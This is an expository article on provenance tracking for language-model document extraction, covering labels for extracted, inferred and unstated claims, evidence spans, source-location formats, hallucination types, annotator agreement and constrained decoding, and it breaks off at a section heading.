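# Provenance tracking in language model outputs: linking each extracted or inferred claim to its place in the document

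## What a provenance record contains and which errors it should expose

Provenance tracking means recording where a piece of information came from. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are often used to read a document and return facts, a summary or an answer, and the reader wants to know which part of the document each claim rests on. A claim here is one checkable statement, or one value in a form that the model fills in. Its provenance record contains a label, a source location, an evidence span (the stretch of text offered in support) and often a short explanation.

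Provenance records become more necessary as documents get longer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a project in which journalists use a model to find officers' names in police use-of-force files. The project has more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. The model returns only a name, so the journalists often read dozens of pages to confirm it. A correct pointer to the source paragraph would spare them most of that reading.

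### One document, three fields

Suppose a tribunal publishes a one-page decision in five numbered sections. Section 1 names the claimant, Ana Lindqvist. Section 2 reads "Date of hearing: 17 January 2012". Section 5 reads "The Tribunal issued this decision 40 days after the hearing." No judge's name appears anywhere. The document is an invention, though its hearing date comes from an example in *SAFEPASSAGE* by Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), who worked with Canadian refugee decisions. A user asks a model for the hearing date, the decision date and the judge. A complete answer looks like this:

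| Field | Value | Label | Source location | Evidence span | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing date | 17 January 2012 | extracted | section 2 | "Date of hearing: 17 January 2012" | none needed |
| Decision date | 26 February 2012 | inferred | sections 2 and 5 | "Date of hearing: 17 January 2012"; "issued this decision 40 days after the hearing" | January has 14 days left after the 17th; 40 − 14 = 26, which gives 26 February |
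| Judge | none | not stated | none | none | no section names a judge |

The label determines how the reader checks the claim. An extracted claim appears in the document in the same or nearly the same words, so the reader only has to look at section 2. For an inferred claim, the reader has to confirm both passages and then redo the arithmetic. A "not stated" label has no passage to point to, so someone has to read the whole page to confirm it. Finer schemes subdivide these three labels.

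Working systems require much the same information. *AtlasNLP* (2026), an atlas of the countries that language datasets represent, collected its facts from research papers with a prompt that required a page number and a quotation of at most twenty words for every field, or else the entry "Not stated". In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which covers multi-document summarization, the model returns each claim with a verbatim quotation and the document's identifier. Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI*, also want to keep the prompt, model version and settings, and they propose separate fields for validation results and expert review. These extra fields matter because a model that makes up a date can also make up a section number. In the table above, the model filled in every cell itself, and nothing there shows that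 anybody compared the quotations with the page.

### How a value can come from outside the document

Much of the older extraction software could not make up a date because it only selected text from the document. A sequence tagger, for instance, marks each word as part of a hearing date or not, then returns the marked words. Strict rule-based extractors also return only text from the document. *Improving Unstructured Data Quality via Updatable Extracted Views* (2025) explains that in some rule languages, extraction also produces the origin of each item as a by-product.

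A language model generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each from its whole vocabulary based on how likely it is given the document, the question and the patterns learned in training. The document makes some words far more likely than others, which is usually enough to keep the answer faithful to it, but no step prevents the model from producing a word that is not in the document.

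*ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared taggers with language models on 530 reports of construction accidents, asking for the passages that explain why each accident happened. It counted a returned passage as hallucinated if it could not be matched to the text of the report. Hallucinated passages made up none of the errors for two taggers. For five language models, the share ranged from 2.0% (the larger of two Qwen models) to 87.4% (a very small Llama model), depending on the model and on whether it looked for all the causes together or one at a time. The taggers still made many mistakes, and both taggers and language models could copy a passage accurately but pick the wrong one. In 44.0% of one tagger's errors, and about half of the larger Qwen model's, the passage was in the report but the human annotators had not marked it as evidence.

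Values that are not in the document can come from parametric memory, which is what a model learned in training. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) points out that parametric memory can conflict with the document. If the training data included a news story that gave another date for the Lindqvist hearing, the model may return that date even when the decision is in its input.

A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. Software splits the document into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then pastes the chunks whose vectors are closest to the query's into the prompt, and the model answers from those chunks.

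Retrieval focuses the model on relevant text but adds a new source of error. Ning and colleagues took a paper containing the phrase "ZnO band gap (3.4 eV)" and gave their system 37 progressively longer stretches of the text around it. As the text grew, irrelevant chunks could outrank the chunk with the number, which then dropped out of the prompt, though it could return when the text grew further. When that chunk is missing, the model answers without the value in its prompt, so "not stated" means only that the retrieved chunks do not contain it.

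### Hallucination and entailment

People now use "hallucination" for almost any false output of a language model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word spread from text with no grounding in the input to text that is factually wrong. The narrower sense is the useful one for document tasks, where a hallucination is a claim that the document does not support, even if the claim is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) defines the term this way for summaries and divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent what is in the document, and extrinsic ones, which add something from outside it.

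*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) gives examples of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in summaries of an article, which reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. The claim that the regulator rejected the vaccine is intrinsic because it contradicts the article. The claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine may well be true, but it is extrinsic because the article does not mention such trials.

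Whether that addition counts as an error depends on the criterion, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines two. An answer fails on faithfulness if the document lacks sufficient evidence for even one of its claims, and this is the criterion that provenance records help to check. An answer fails on factual correctness only if the document contradicts one of its claims or if a specific factual claim in it is untrue. A model that correctly recalls who heard the Lindqvist case therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness.

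The symbol ⊨ means entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. Small classifiers or language models can test for this by taking the passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, then classifying the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, Barrow and colleagues pair the premise "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012" with the hypothesis "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17". For the tribunal's decision date, the premise has to contain both passages, because section 5 alone entails nothing about February.

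### The errors

An invented value has no basis in the document or anywhere else, such as a judge called R. Halloran who does not exist. Ning and colleagues ran twelve variants of extraction tools over 200 papers to collect bandgaps, an electronic property of materials, and counted 265 cases in which the material or the value was absent from the paper. Invention is a particular risk when a document contains nothing to extract. Of the 200 papers, 163 contained no bandgap, and the three variants built on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, returned records for 33% to 42% of those. The other tools did so for at most 6%. The models in the study are now old, so the kinds of error are more informative than the rates. An invented value is the easiest error to expose because the document has no passage to quote for it.

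An error is harder to catch when the model's claim is true but isn't in the document. For example, a court decision may not name its judge, and the model may supply the correct name from memory. A reader who looks the name up elsewhere will find that it is correct, but a list of which decisions name their judges will now have a false entry. The next name the model supplies from memory may be wrong, and it will look no different. Only comparing the output with the document will reveal these errors.

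Sometimes the cited passage is in the document but does not support the claim. Barrow and colleagues show a record that classifies a hearing as private and cites the words "date(s) of hearing" as evidence. Another gives the location as Canada, citing "refugee protection division". Both phrases are in the documents, so a text search does not reveal the problem. *Attributable by Construction* acknowledges that its own method has the same limit, since finding a quotation does not guarantee that it entails the claim.

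A value can also appear in the document but belong to another person or item, as when the model returns Ana Lindqvist as the judge. These errors were more common than outright invention in the bandgap study. Ning and colleagues counted 461 cases where the number was real but was not a bandgap, 394 where the material was real but the paper gave no bandgap for it, and 14 where materials had exchanged values. Babaiha and colleagues list medical examples, such as a figure attached to the wrong trial endpoint or a subgroup's result extended to all patients. Very short evidence spans hide this kind of error. For example, "17 January 2012" could fit any date field unless the span includes the preceding words "Date of hearing".

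Labeling an inference as extracted is an error even when the claim is correct. If the record marks 26 February 2012 as extracted, a reader who trusts the label won't know that the date was calculated. *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025) found that models often did this with laboratory procedures, filling gaps in the text with what such procedures typically involve, while expert annotators kept to what the text states. Many of these guesses may be sensible, so readers can easily accept them without checking the source.

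A page number alone exposes few of these errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swapped columns and rows, which made 40 cells wrong, and cited page numbers when confirming them. It caught one of four random excerpts the researchers had inserted and cited specific pages as the source of two others. The test was small, but it shows how easily a model can produce a precise-looking location for wrong data.

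Facts that the model misses leave no record to inspect, unless the user asked for a particular field and the model returned "not stated", an entry that someone could challenge. In the bandgap study, the tool with the highest recall found 43 of the 220 values that human readers had found.

### Provenance before language models

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for database values. "Where" provenance is the location a value comes from, and "why" provenance is the source data that influenced its existence. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates both with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, another lists tours, and a query asks for the name and number of every agency with a boat tour. One row of the result is HarborCruz, 831-3000. The where-provenance of the name is one cell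 in the agency table. The why-provenance of the row is a pair of source rows, the agency's entry and its boat tour to Monterey. The paper calls such a pair a witness, meaning a set of source rows sufficient to put the row in the result.

The tribunal's hearing date has a where-provenance in this sense, which is section 2. The decision date can't be copied from any place in the document, but it has a witness, which consists of sections 2 and 5 together.

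In April 2013, the web standards body W3C published PROV, a vocabulary for describing the provenance of data in general. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes entities, the activities that use and produce them, and the people or software responsible. One entity can derive from another, and quotation is one kind of derivation. The standard does not specify when a derivation holds, so whoever writes the record has to decide by other means. In the standard's example, an artist mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity involved the paint, but the painting does not derive from it.

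Software built around language models has adopted this vocabulary. TrustGraph, for example, uses a model to turn documents into a network of facts. According to its *Explainability* page, it links each group of facts to a chunk of text, the chunk to a page, and the page to a document. Each link has the PROV name "wasDerivedFrom". The chain identifies the chunk that the model was processing, but it does not establish that the chunk supports the fact. A fact that the model fabricated while processing the chunk would get the same link as one it copied from the text.

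In a database, the text of the query shows which cell a value came from. The name HarborCruz appears in both tables of the travel website, and a query that takes it from the table of tours returns the same result as one that takes it from the other table, but with different where-provenance. A language model has no such query to read. Lin and colleagues treat the model as a black box, so they cannot track provenance through its steps and instead reverse-engineer it after the model answers. The model's own account is a poor substitute because, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026) warns in a study of automated legal rules, an explanation in natural language may not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could give the hearing date from memory and then cite section 2, which happens to give the same date. The section would support the claim, but the citation would not be faithful,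 because the model did not rely on the section to produce it.

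## Labelling claims as extracted, inferred or not stated

A citation alone shows the reader where to look, but not whether the claim is stated there or was inferred from the text. The tribunal's decision date, 26 February 2012, was calculated and does not appear in the cited sections, so a reader who looks for it there may reject a correct answer. If the date is labelled "inferred", the reader knows to check the calculation instead.

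*VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to questions about scientific papers, where the evidence may be a sentence, a table or a figure. A box drawn around a table shows where the support is, but not whether the model read a single cell, condensed several, or compared two columns to reach a conclusion. Each of these calls for a different check. The label records only the model's proposed use of the evidence and does not guarantee that the evidence is correct. A reviewer can dispute the label as well as the value.

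A reader checking a "not stated" label should look for implied information as well as the exact words. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to judge facts that two models had inferred from sentences. The crowdworkers accepted most of the facts but consistently proposed many more. *EarlyDx* (2026) tests whether models can find the diagnoses that the clinical notes from an emergency visit support. It counts a diagnosis as explicit if its full title, or every content word in it, occurs in the notes, and 43% of the diagnoses are explicit by this definition. Models without training for the task found 37% to 65% of the explicit diagnoses. General-purpose models found 9% to 31% of the implicit ones, and medical models found 3% to 6%. Neither study is about "not stated" answers, but a model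 that misses an implied diagnosis when listing diagnoses would probably also miss it when filling in a form.

### Two labels, then three

The simplest scheme separates what a model extracted from what it inferred. *Detection & Extraction Workflows*, a chapter of an online textbook, argues for it with the story of a team that uses a model to build a knowledge graph (a network of entities and their relationships) from agency reports. When someone asks where one of the relationships came from, the team finds that the model inferred it from reports that never state it. The inference was plausible, but nothing in the graph distinguished it from relationships that the reports do state. The chapter calls this "confidence laundering", meaning that the tidy format suggests a verification that nobody carried out. *Comparability in the public olfactory record* (2026), which deals with published data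 on smells, gives a similar reason for marking derived values. Users who cannot tell how well each value is supported will rely on the weakest as if it were the strongest.

The textbook chapter requires every item to cite the text it came from. If the model cannot point to a passage, the item is an inference and should be labelled as one. This keeps untraceable items out of the extracted group, but it puts supported inferences and inventions under the same label. Both the tribunal's decision date and R. Halloran, the invented judge, would be labelled "inferred", although the document contains premises only for the date, in sections 2 and 5.

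A third label for missing information gives the model an alternative to inventing an answer. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system for lawyers who review a company's documents before a merger or acquisition. For each question, such as which law governs a contract, LEXI returns an answer, an explanation and verbatim snippets with page numbers. It labels the answer "exact" if the model copied it, "inferred" if the model deduced or reformatted it, and "not_found" if the information is absent. The model is instructed to return "not_found" instead of guessing.

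Long documents complicate the "not_found" label. LEXI splits them into overlapping chunks of several pages and sends each chunk to the model separately. The model should return "not_found" for a chunk without the governing-law clause, even if the clause appears ten pages later, so the label applies only to that chunk until a further call to the model reconciles the answers from all the chunks.

LEXI's rule that reformatted values are labelled "inferred" is debatable. The label applies even when the model returns the hearing date as 2012-01-17, which the reader can check with a glance at section 2. The rule makes more sense when a document gives the date as 03/04/2012 and the model has to decide whether that means March or April. But the same label covers both a change of punctuation and a legal deduction, and reviewers who see it mostly on trivial cases may stop paying attention to it.

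*AtlasNLP* also uses three labels for the country whose people or content a language dataset represents. A country is "explicit" if the documentation directly connects it with the data, the participants or how the data was collected. It is "inferred" if the evidence is indirect but specific. Egyptian Arabic can be evidence for Egypt, for example, but Spanish alone is not specific enough to infer a country. All other cases are "unattributed", including those where the only clue is the location of the authors' university. Of the 13,462 records in the main collection, 2,447 have an explicit country, 1,059 have only an inferred one and 9,956 have none. The labels let the researchers use the explicit countries for the main analyses, then repeat the key analyses with the inferred countries added to see whether the conclusions change.

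### Quotation, compression and inference

A summary of three paragraphs fits badly into these schemes, since it may copy no sentence and yet add no conclusion of its own. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, provide a label for it. Their task is to trace each sentence of a finished text to the source sentences behind it and to label each link with one of four relations:

- **Quotation:** the sentence copies a source sentence in full or in part.
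- **Compression:** the sentence paraphrases or summarizes source sentences.
- **Inference:** the sentence follows logically from one or more source sentences.
- **Others:** anything else, such as a sentence that negates or contradicts its source.

TROVE labels each link between a sentence and a source sentence, so one sentence can have several labels. For example, it might compress two source sentences and quote a third. TROVE has no equivalent of "not stated" because it starts from existing text and has no empty fields to explain.

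In the manual for TROVE's human annotators, "inference" is broader than in the definition and includes expansion, where the sentence elaborates on the source or adds new details. A detail that does not follow from the source is a hallucination relative to the document, and labelling it an inference would hide that.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, use the same relations for a model that writes an answer and its provenance together, but they drop "others" because it is very rare and has no clear meaning as a catch-all, so it is a poor target for training. This leaves the model with no label for a sentence that reverses what its source says. The validators instead remove such examples from the data.

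The two schemes also differ on paraphrase. Suppose a model reads section 5 of the tribunal's decision, "The Tribunal issued this decision 40 days after the hearing", and writes "The Tribunal released its decision 40 days after the hearing took place". The new sentence is no shorter and draws no conclusion. It is a compression under TROVE's definitions, which limit quotation to copied text and class paraphrase as compression, but a quotation under GenProve's, which count close paraphrase of a source sentence as quotation. A reader will compare the wording under either label, but one who sees "compression" will also look for something the model left out.

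The boundary is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. TROVE's annotator manual lists paraphrase under quotation, which contradicts the definition in the body of the paper. GenProve's protocol for expert validators instead limits quotation to minor grammatical changes, such as tense or word order, and requires them to correct the label on a loose paraphrase. Whether replacing "issued" with "released" makes a paraphrase close or loose is a matter of opinion, so the Lindqvist sentence could get either label in either project.

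Combining sentences causes a similar problem. One of GenProve's examples is a sentence that gives the renewal and premiere dates of the television series *Bunk'd*, each taken from a different source sentence. GenProve labels both links as quotation, whereas TROVE's manual treats a sentence that combines information from several sources as a fusion, a kind of compression.

*VisProve* uses the most recent version of the scheme, which distinguishes quotation (direct reading and minor rephrasing), compression (condensing explicit information) and inference (comparison, calculation and reasoning). Of the 8,523 evidence regions in its dataset, 76.9% are quotations, 20.3% inferences and only 2.8% compressions. Compression may therefore matter less for answering specific questions than for summaries. Junnan Zhu is an author of all three papers, so the reuse of the scheme is weak evidence that other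 researchers find it natural.

| What the model did | Hübers and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | *GenProve* | *VisProve* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the words | exact | quotation | quotation | quotation |
| Changed only the format | inferred | no explicit rule | no explicit rule | no explicit rule |
| Paraphrased closely | no explicit rule | compression (quotation in the annotator manual) | quotation | quotation if the change is minor |
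| Condensed a longer passage | no explicit rule | compression | compression | compression |
| Calculated or deduced | inferred | inference | inference | inference |
| Found no support | not_found | no label | no label | no label |

### Building and testing TROVE

TROVE contains 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences with their sources and relations. They come from three public collections and cover eleven kinds of text, including news summaries, meeting summaries and answers that draw on several documents. The texts are those collections' reference outputs, so TROVE contains no language model hallucinations, a limitation that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

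The annotation had three stages. First, three search methods each picked the ten source sentences most relevant to a target sentence. One matched keywords, one compared vectors that represent meaning, and one looked for shared sequences of text. A source sentence became a candidate if at least two methods picked it. Next, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the real sources from the candidates and assigned one of ten detailed relations, such as copy, paraphrase or fusion, which the researchers then merged into the final four. Finally, eight graduate students reviewed every choice and searched the documents for sentences that GPT-4o had missed. In one case, it had missed two source sentences containing "12,000 books" and "digital reading machine", both closely connected to the target. This stage took the students about 510 hours, or nearly six minutes per sentence.

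Zhu and colleagues then tested eleven models on the task, with between 6 billion and 671 billion parameters where the size is public. Each model worked both from the source text, split into pieces if it was too long, and from only the candidate sentences returned by the search methods. The overall score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the source sentences and one for labelling the relations. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones.

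All eleven models scored higher with retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 9.6 to 51.2, the highest score, and GPT-4o rose from 44.9 to 49.0. Among the models with public weights, Qwen2.5-14B did best, rising from 26.0 to 40.7. Every model scored lower on relations than on sources. With retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62 to 65 for finding the sources, depending on the averaging method, but about 39 for the relations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

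The design also favours retrieval, because the models received candidates from the same search methods that supplied candidates for the reference answers. Human annotators could add sentences that the search had missed, but they started from its results. GPT-4o may have a similar advantage, since it wrote the first draft of the labels it was later tested on.

With retrieval, GPT-4o's most common error was labelling quotations as compression, which it did 533 times. The unclear boundary between the two labels may explain part of this. The reference labels count paraphrase as quotation, but the test prompt did not mention paraphrase. It described quotation as copying with slight modifications and compression as condensing, so neither description fitted a freely reworded sentence.

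### How far annotators agree

To test the reliability of the labels, Zhu and colleagues gave 10% of the examples to more than one annotator and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Chance matters because two people who label almost everything "quotation" will agree most of the time even if neither reads the text. The formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. To get Pₑ, one squares each label's share of all the labels and adds the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

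Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), two annotators with a background in fact-checking judged whether statements taken from fact-checking articles made sense on their own. They agreed on 87% of the statements, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.255. Because they judged most of the statements to be self-contained, they would have agreed on about 83% by chance.

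In TROVE, the annotators agreed better on where a sentence came from than on how it used its source:

| Texts | Kappa for source sentences | Kappa for relation |
|---|---|---|
| English, one document | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| English, several documents | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Chinese, one document | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Chinese, several documents | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the annotation is reliable seems generous for the relations. The agreement rate implied by a kappa of 0.49 to 0.62 depends on how common each label is. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 33%, and these kappas correspond to annotators agreeing on 66% to 75% of the links. With the label shares in the VisProve dataset, chance agreement is 63%, and the same kappas correspond to 81% to 86%. Two trained people would therefore label between one link in seven and one in three differently. Independent agreement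 may be lower still, because TROVE's annotators were reviewing GPT-4o's suggestions and may have accepted the same doubtful ones.

Other labelling projects show a similar pattern. *FactAppeal* (2025) marks how news articles support factual statements. Its two annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 for direct quotes and 0.67 for indirect ones, where the wording is further from what the speaker said. The annotators in *From Articles to Premises* also sorted statements into documents, statistics, quotes and context. They agreed on only 58%, with an alpha of 0.441, and disagreed mainly about "context", the vaguest of the four. This supports GenProve's decision to drop "others".

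Because agreement between annotators is low, labels are much more useful for directing a reviewer to the right check than as a measurement. Confusing quotation with compression does little harm when the reviewer can see the source sentence. But if a model's labels match one annotator's 75% of the time, the remaining 25% may be no more than the usual disagreement between two annotators.

A mechanical rule avoids the disagreement because a program applies it the same way every time. *EarlyDx*, for example, checks whether the words of a diagnosis appear in the notes. But such a rule misses synonyms. A note that says "heart attack" would not count as stating "myocardial infarction", although any doctor would say that it does.

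### Imposing labels with a prompt

Most systems get their labels by asking for them. The first stage of *AtlasNLP* used a prompt that told GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to extract facts about datasets from research papers "conservatively and auditably". Besides the page number and quotation of at most twenty words for every value, or else "Not stated", it had these rules:

- Do not guess, and do not infer beyond the available evidence.
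- Fill in all required fields.
- If the paper describes several datasets, identify the main one or flag the ambiguity.

The rules depend on one another. The model has to fill in every field, so it cannot skip a difficult one, but it can write "Not stated" there. Any other answer is harder to give because the evidence rule requires a quotation with it. The software also put page markers into the paper's text so the model could copy a page number instead of estimating one. These rules do not show how much the "Not stated" option reduces hallucination.

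The prompt had no label for inferences, and its rule against guessing did not make clear whether they were allowed. No sentence states the date of the tribunal's decision, but it can be inferred from the evidence. One model might return 26 February with two quotations while another writes "Not stated", and both answers would arguably follow the rule.

Despite the rules, human reviewers found the wrong country in 187 of 400 randomly chosen records from this first stage. The record for a dataset called Non-Cooperative Guess What?! gave the United States because the dataset's creators worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper describes the participants only as native English speakers. An author's affiliation has a page number and fits into twenty words, so it can satisfy the evidence rule even when it doesn't support the claim.

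The researchers then tightened the criteria and processed all the papers again. A newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, first collected the evidence for each country. In a separate call, it classified each proposed country as explicit, inferred or unsupported, without seeing the original answer. Of the 187 wrong countries, 177 no longer counted as explicit. Of 98 datasets for which the reviewers had found no supported country, 97 now had none. The model, the criteria and the procedure all changed at once, so it is hard to know which helped most.

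The new procedure also gave an explicit country for only 87 of the 181 records in which human curators had found one. The curators had searched dataset websites and code repositories as well as the papers, so some of the missing countries may not have been in the papers. Still, users of this collection should read "unattributed" as a reason to look further, not as a sign that the dataset represents no particular country.

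### Inferences labelled as extracted

The most misleading labelling error is to mark an inference as extracted, because it leads the reader to do the quicker check. No study seems to have directly measured how often models do this when they label their own claims. The study of laboratory procedures described earlier found that models often presented guesses as extracted facts, but it did not test a labelling scheme. Hübers and colleagues had an expert compare 41 of LEXI's answers with reference answers, and all 41 matched, but the comparison did not cover the source snippets. They report no accuracy for the labels.

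TROVE offers an indirect estimate, for a model labelling sentences that someone else had written. Of 672 true inferences, GPT-4o with retrieval labelled 299 correctly and called 311 compressions, so it could have called at most 62, or 9%, quotations. If a scheme with only two labels counted compression as extracted, at least 46% of the inferences would be mislabelled as extracted. The figures may overstate the model's accuracy, since Zhu and colleagues used pass@5, a measure that normally gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds.

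The review of *AtlasNLP* comes closest to a direct measurement. Human reviewers judged that the evidence for a country was inferred in 85 cases, and the revised procedure wrongly labelled two of these as explicit. That rate is low, but the researchers had used the same 400 records to find the faults they then corrected, so new records might produce more errors. A case also counted as correct if the procedure gave no country, so the model did not necessarily recognize the other 83 as inferences.

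There is more evidence on the narrower question of whether the text a model presents as a quotation really is one. *EVis+* (2026), a system that draws insights from geoscience papers, produced 1,338 quoted passages. An automated check found that 24.1% were verbatim, 41.9% were nearly verbatim, 26.8% were paraphrases, and the rest had no adequate match in the papers. In *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), which compared four language models, between 1% and 30% of the answers with citations contained a quotation that was not verbatim. These figures describe only the quotations, and a claim with an inexact quotation may still be a correct extraction. But a reader who checks an extracted claim only against the quotation in its record may be comparing it with the model's paraphrase.

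## Recording where in the document a claim comes from

A model's quotation may be a paraphrase, so the record needs a source location that lets the reader find the passage itself. The location can take several forms, shown here for the hearing date in the tribunal's decision. The table-cell row assumes that the tribunal had set out its details in two columns.

| Kind of address | Hearing date | What the reader does |
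|---|---|---|
| Section heading | section 2 | finds the heading and reads the section |
| Page | page 1 | reads down the page until the date appears |
| Numbered sentence | sentence 2 | needs the numbers printed in the text, or software that highlights the sentence |
| Character range | characters 17 to 32 of section 2 | needs software that highlights the range |
| Table cell | row "Date of hearing", column 2 | finds the table, then the row and column |
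| Box on a page image | a rectangle on page 1 | looks at the highlighted rectangle |

### What produces each address and what breaks it

A model can copy a **section heading** from the text, or software can detect headings from the layout and attach them to the passages below. The heading moves with its text, so it still identifies the passage after a change of font or file format. It becomes unreliable if a new version renumbers the sections, or if a contract and its annex both have a section called "Notices". The longer the section, the longer a reader takes to check the claim against it.

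Ironclad engineers Kutiyanawala, Zhou and colleagues present a prompt for their company's contract software in *Systems for Grounding AI Extraction in the Source Document*. It tells the model to describe in words where it found each value. The model should give a numbered section if possible, otherwise a titled section, otherwise nearby text such as a signature block, and a position on the page only as a last resort. Every description must also include five to ten neighbouring words, so a heading alone is not enough. The prompt also tells the model to check whether a person could find the text in under ten seconds, but the engineers report no timings of real readers.

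A **page number** comes from the PDF file or from markers that software puts into the text. A word-processor document can break into different pages on another computer, and the number printed on a page often differs from the page's position in the file. Numbering conventions also cause mistakes. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, defines the end of a page range as the first page not included, so a citation to page 5 alone starts at 5 and ends at 6.

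To number sentences, software has to decide where they end. A simple program might split a sentence after the full stop in "Ironclad Corp.", which shifts every later number by one. Adding a sentence in a new version of the document also shifts the later numbers. Forms and lists may contain no sentences, so Anthropic lets developers choose how to divide such documents into blocks.

A **character range** is the most exact way to record a location, but also the most easily broken by edits. Software counts characters from the start of the text, usually from 0, and excludes the character at the end position. In "Date of hearing: 17 January 2012", the date has the range 17 to 32. If a new version of the line begins with the word "Amended" and a space, the same range contains "earing: 17 Janu". Invisible changes can also make a range wrong, because Unicode, the standard for encoding text, can store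 an accented letter as one character or two.

Linking a claim to a **table cell** requires software that recognizes rows and columns. LlamaIndex's *Granular Bounding Boxes*, for example, describes a document parser that returns the positions of words, lines and cells. Such software can misread merged cells, and adding a row to the table changes the row numbers below it. Cells matter because, as Babaiha and colleagues point out, biomedical papers often give doses, effect sizes and uncertainties in tables and figures instead of the main text. The reader also needs the row and column headings, since "3.4" means little without them.

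A **box** usually comes from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a scanned page into text and records the position of each word. OCR can misread a character, lose a word or split one at the end of a line. These errors may make a text search fail, but the reader can still use the box to find the place in the original image and see the error. Boxes no longer point to the right place when the page layout changes or someone crops or rotates the scan.

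Each of these addresses refers to one version of a file, so the record should identify that version. If the record also contains the quotation, software can search for the passage when the address no longer works. For numbered sentences and chunks, the record also needs to include how the software divided the text. Babaiha and colleagues include these segmentation decisions among the things to preserve.

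### Asking the model for the address

The simplest way to get a claim's address is to have the model write it, but this works badly for character ranges. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) asked models to mark the names of people, organizations and places in a text. They scored the results with an F1 based on character overlap between the model's spans and the reference spans. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 27.7 out of 100 when it had to give character positions and 81.7 when it quoted each name and software located the quotation.

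Models process text in tokens, which are words or word fragments, so character positions aren't directly available to them. The character ranges they gave often started or ended mid-word. When Semin and colleagues inserted the current character position before each word, the Llama model's score rose to 70.0 because it could copy these numbers, much like the page markers in *AtlasNLP*. But the researchers suspect that the inserted numbers also made the text harder for the models to understand.

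Numbering larger units interrupts the text less. In a separate step, the Ironclad system gives a model the value, a description of its location and a numbered list of the words OCR found. In the engineers' example, "Chief Executive Officer" appears twice on a page of 847 tokens. The description mentions the signature block, so the model chooses tokens 812 to 814 instead of 31 to 33, and the software looks up their bounding boxes. But a model can still choose a valid number from the wrong passage.

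### Allowing only valid addresses

A language model computes each token's probability from a score called a logit. Constrained decoding sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. For example, if a document has 40 numbered sentences, the software can block every number above 40 in the citation field.

The same technique can force a quotation to match the document. In Semin and colleagues' method, LogitMatch, the model writes freely until it reaches the field for the quotation. The first token of the quotation must occur in the document. After that, the model can only continue with the text that follows that token in the document, or end the quotation. A model that has quoted "Date of hearing: 17 January" can go on to "2012" or stop, but it can't write "2013".

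LogitMatch does not identify which occurrence of a repeated word or phrase the model is quoting. The word "hearing" appears in both section 2 and section 5 of the tribunal's decision, so a quotation of just that word could come from either section. Štulc and Drchal (2026) solve this in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* by making the model copy out the whole input and insert tags around the passages it selects. Software tracks the model's place in the text and blocks any token that is neither the next piece of the input nor part of a valid tag. The position of the tags then gives the exact location of each passage.

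Štulc and Drchal ran this method 255,312 times with six open models, and only 56 runs (0.022%) failed to reproduce the input, because the model ran out of tokens or never finished its reasoning. They compared it with a method in which the model returns each passage with a short piece of surrounding text, and software then searches the input for that text. That method lost 8.5% of the passages because the surrounding text did not match the input, and 22.4% on a set of legal questions. Enforcing only the output format did not help, since a well-formed field can still contain text that isn't in the document.

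The constraint guarantees that an address exists, but the address may still be wrong. The search method was more accurate than constrained tagging on four of the six datasets. One reason is that a model copying the whole text passes every possible passage and tends to tag too many. The passages it tags are also too long. On the legal questions, they were 138 characters long, compared with 63 in the reference answers. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), which presents another copying constraint, also treats how far to copy and where to stop as decisions the method has to make.

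Constrained tagging also uses many tokens on long documents. On the legal questions, models without a reasoning step wrote 3.6 times as many tokens with constrained tagging as with the search method. The technique needs access to the logits, which a chat service that returns only text does not provide.

### Finding the passage afterwards

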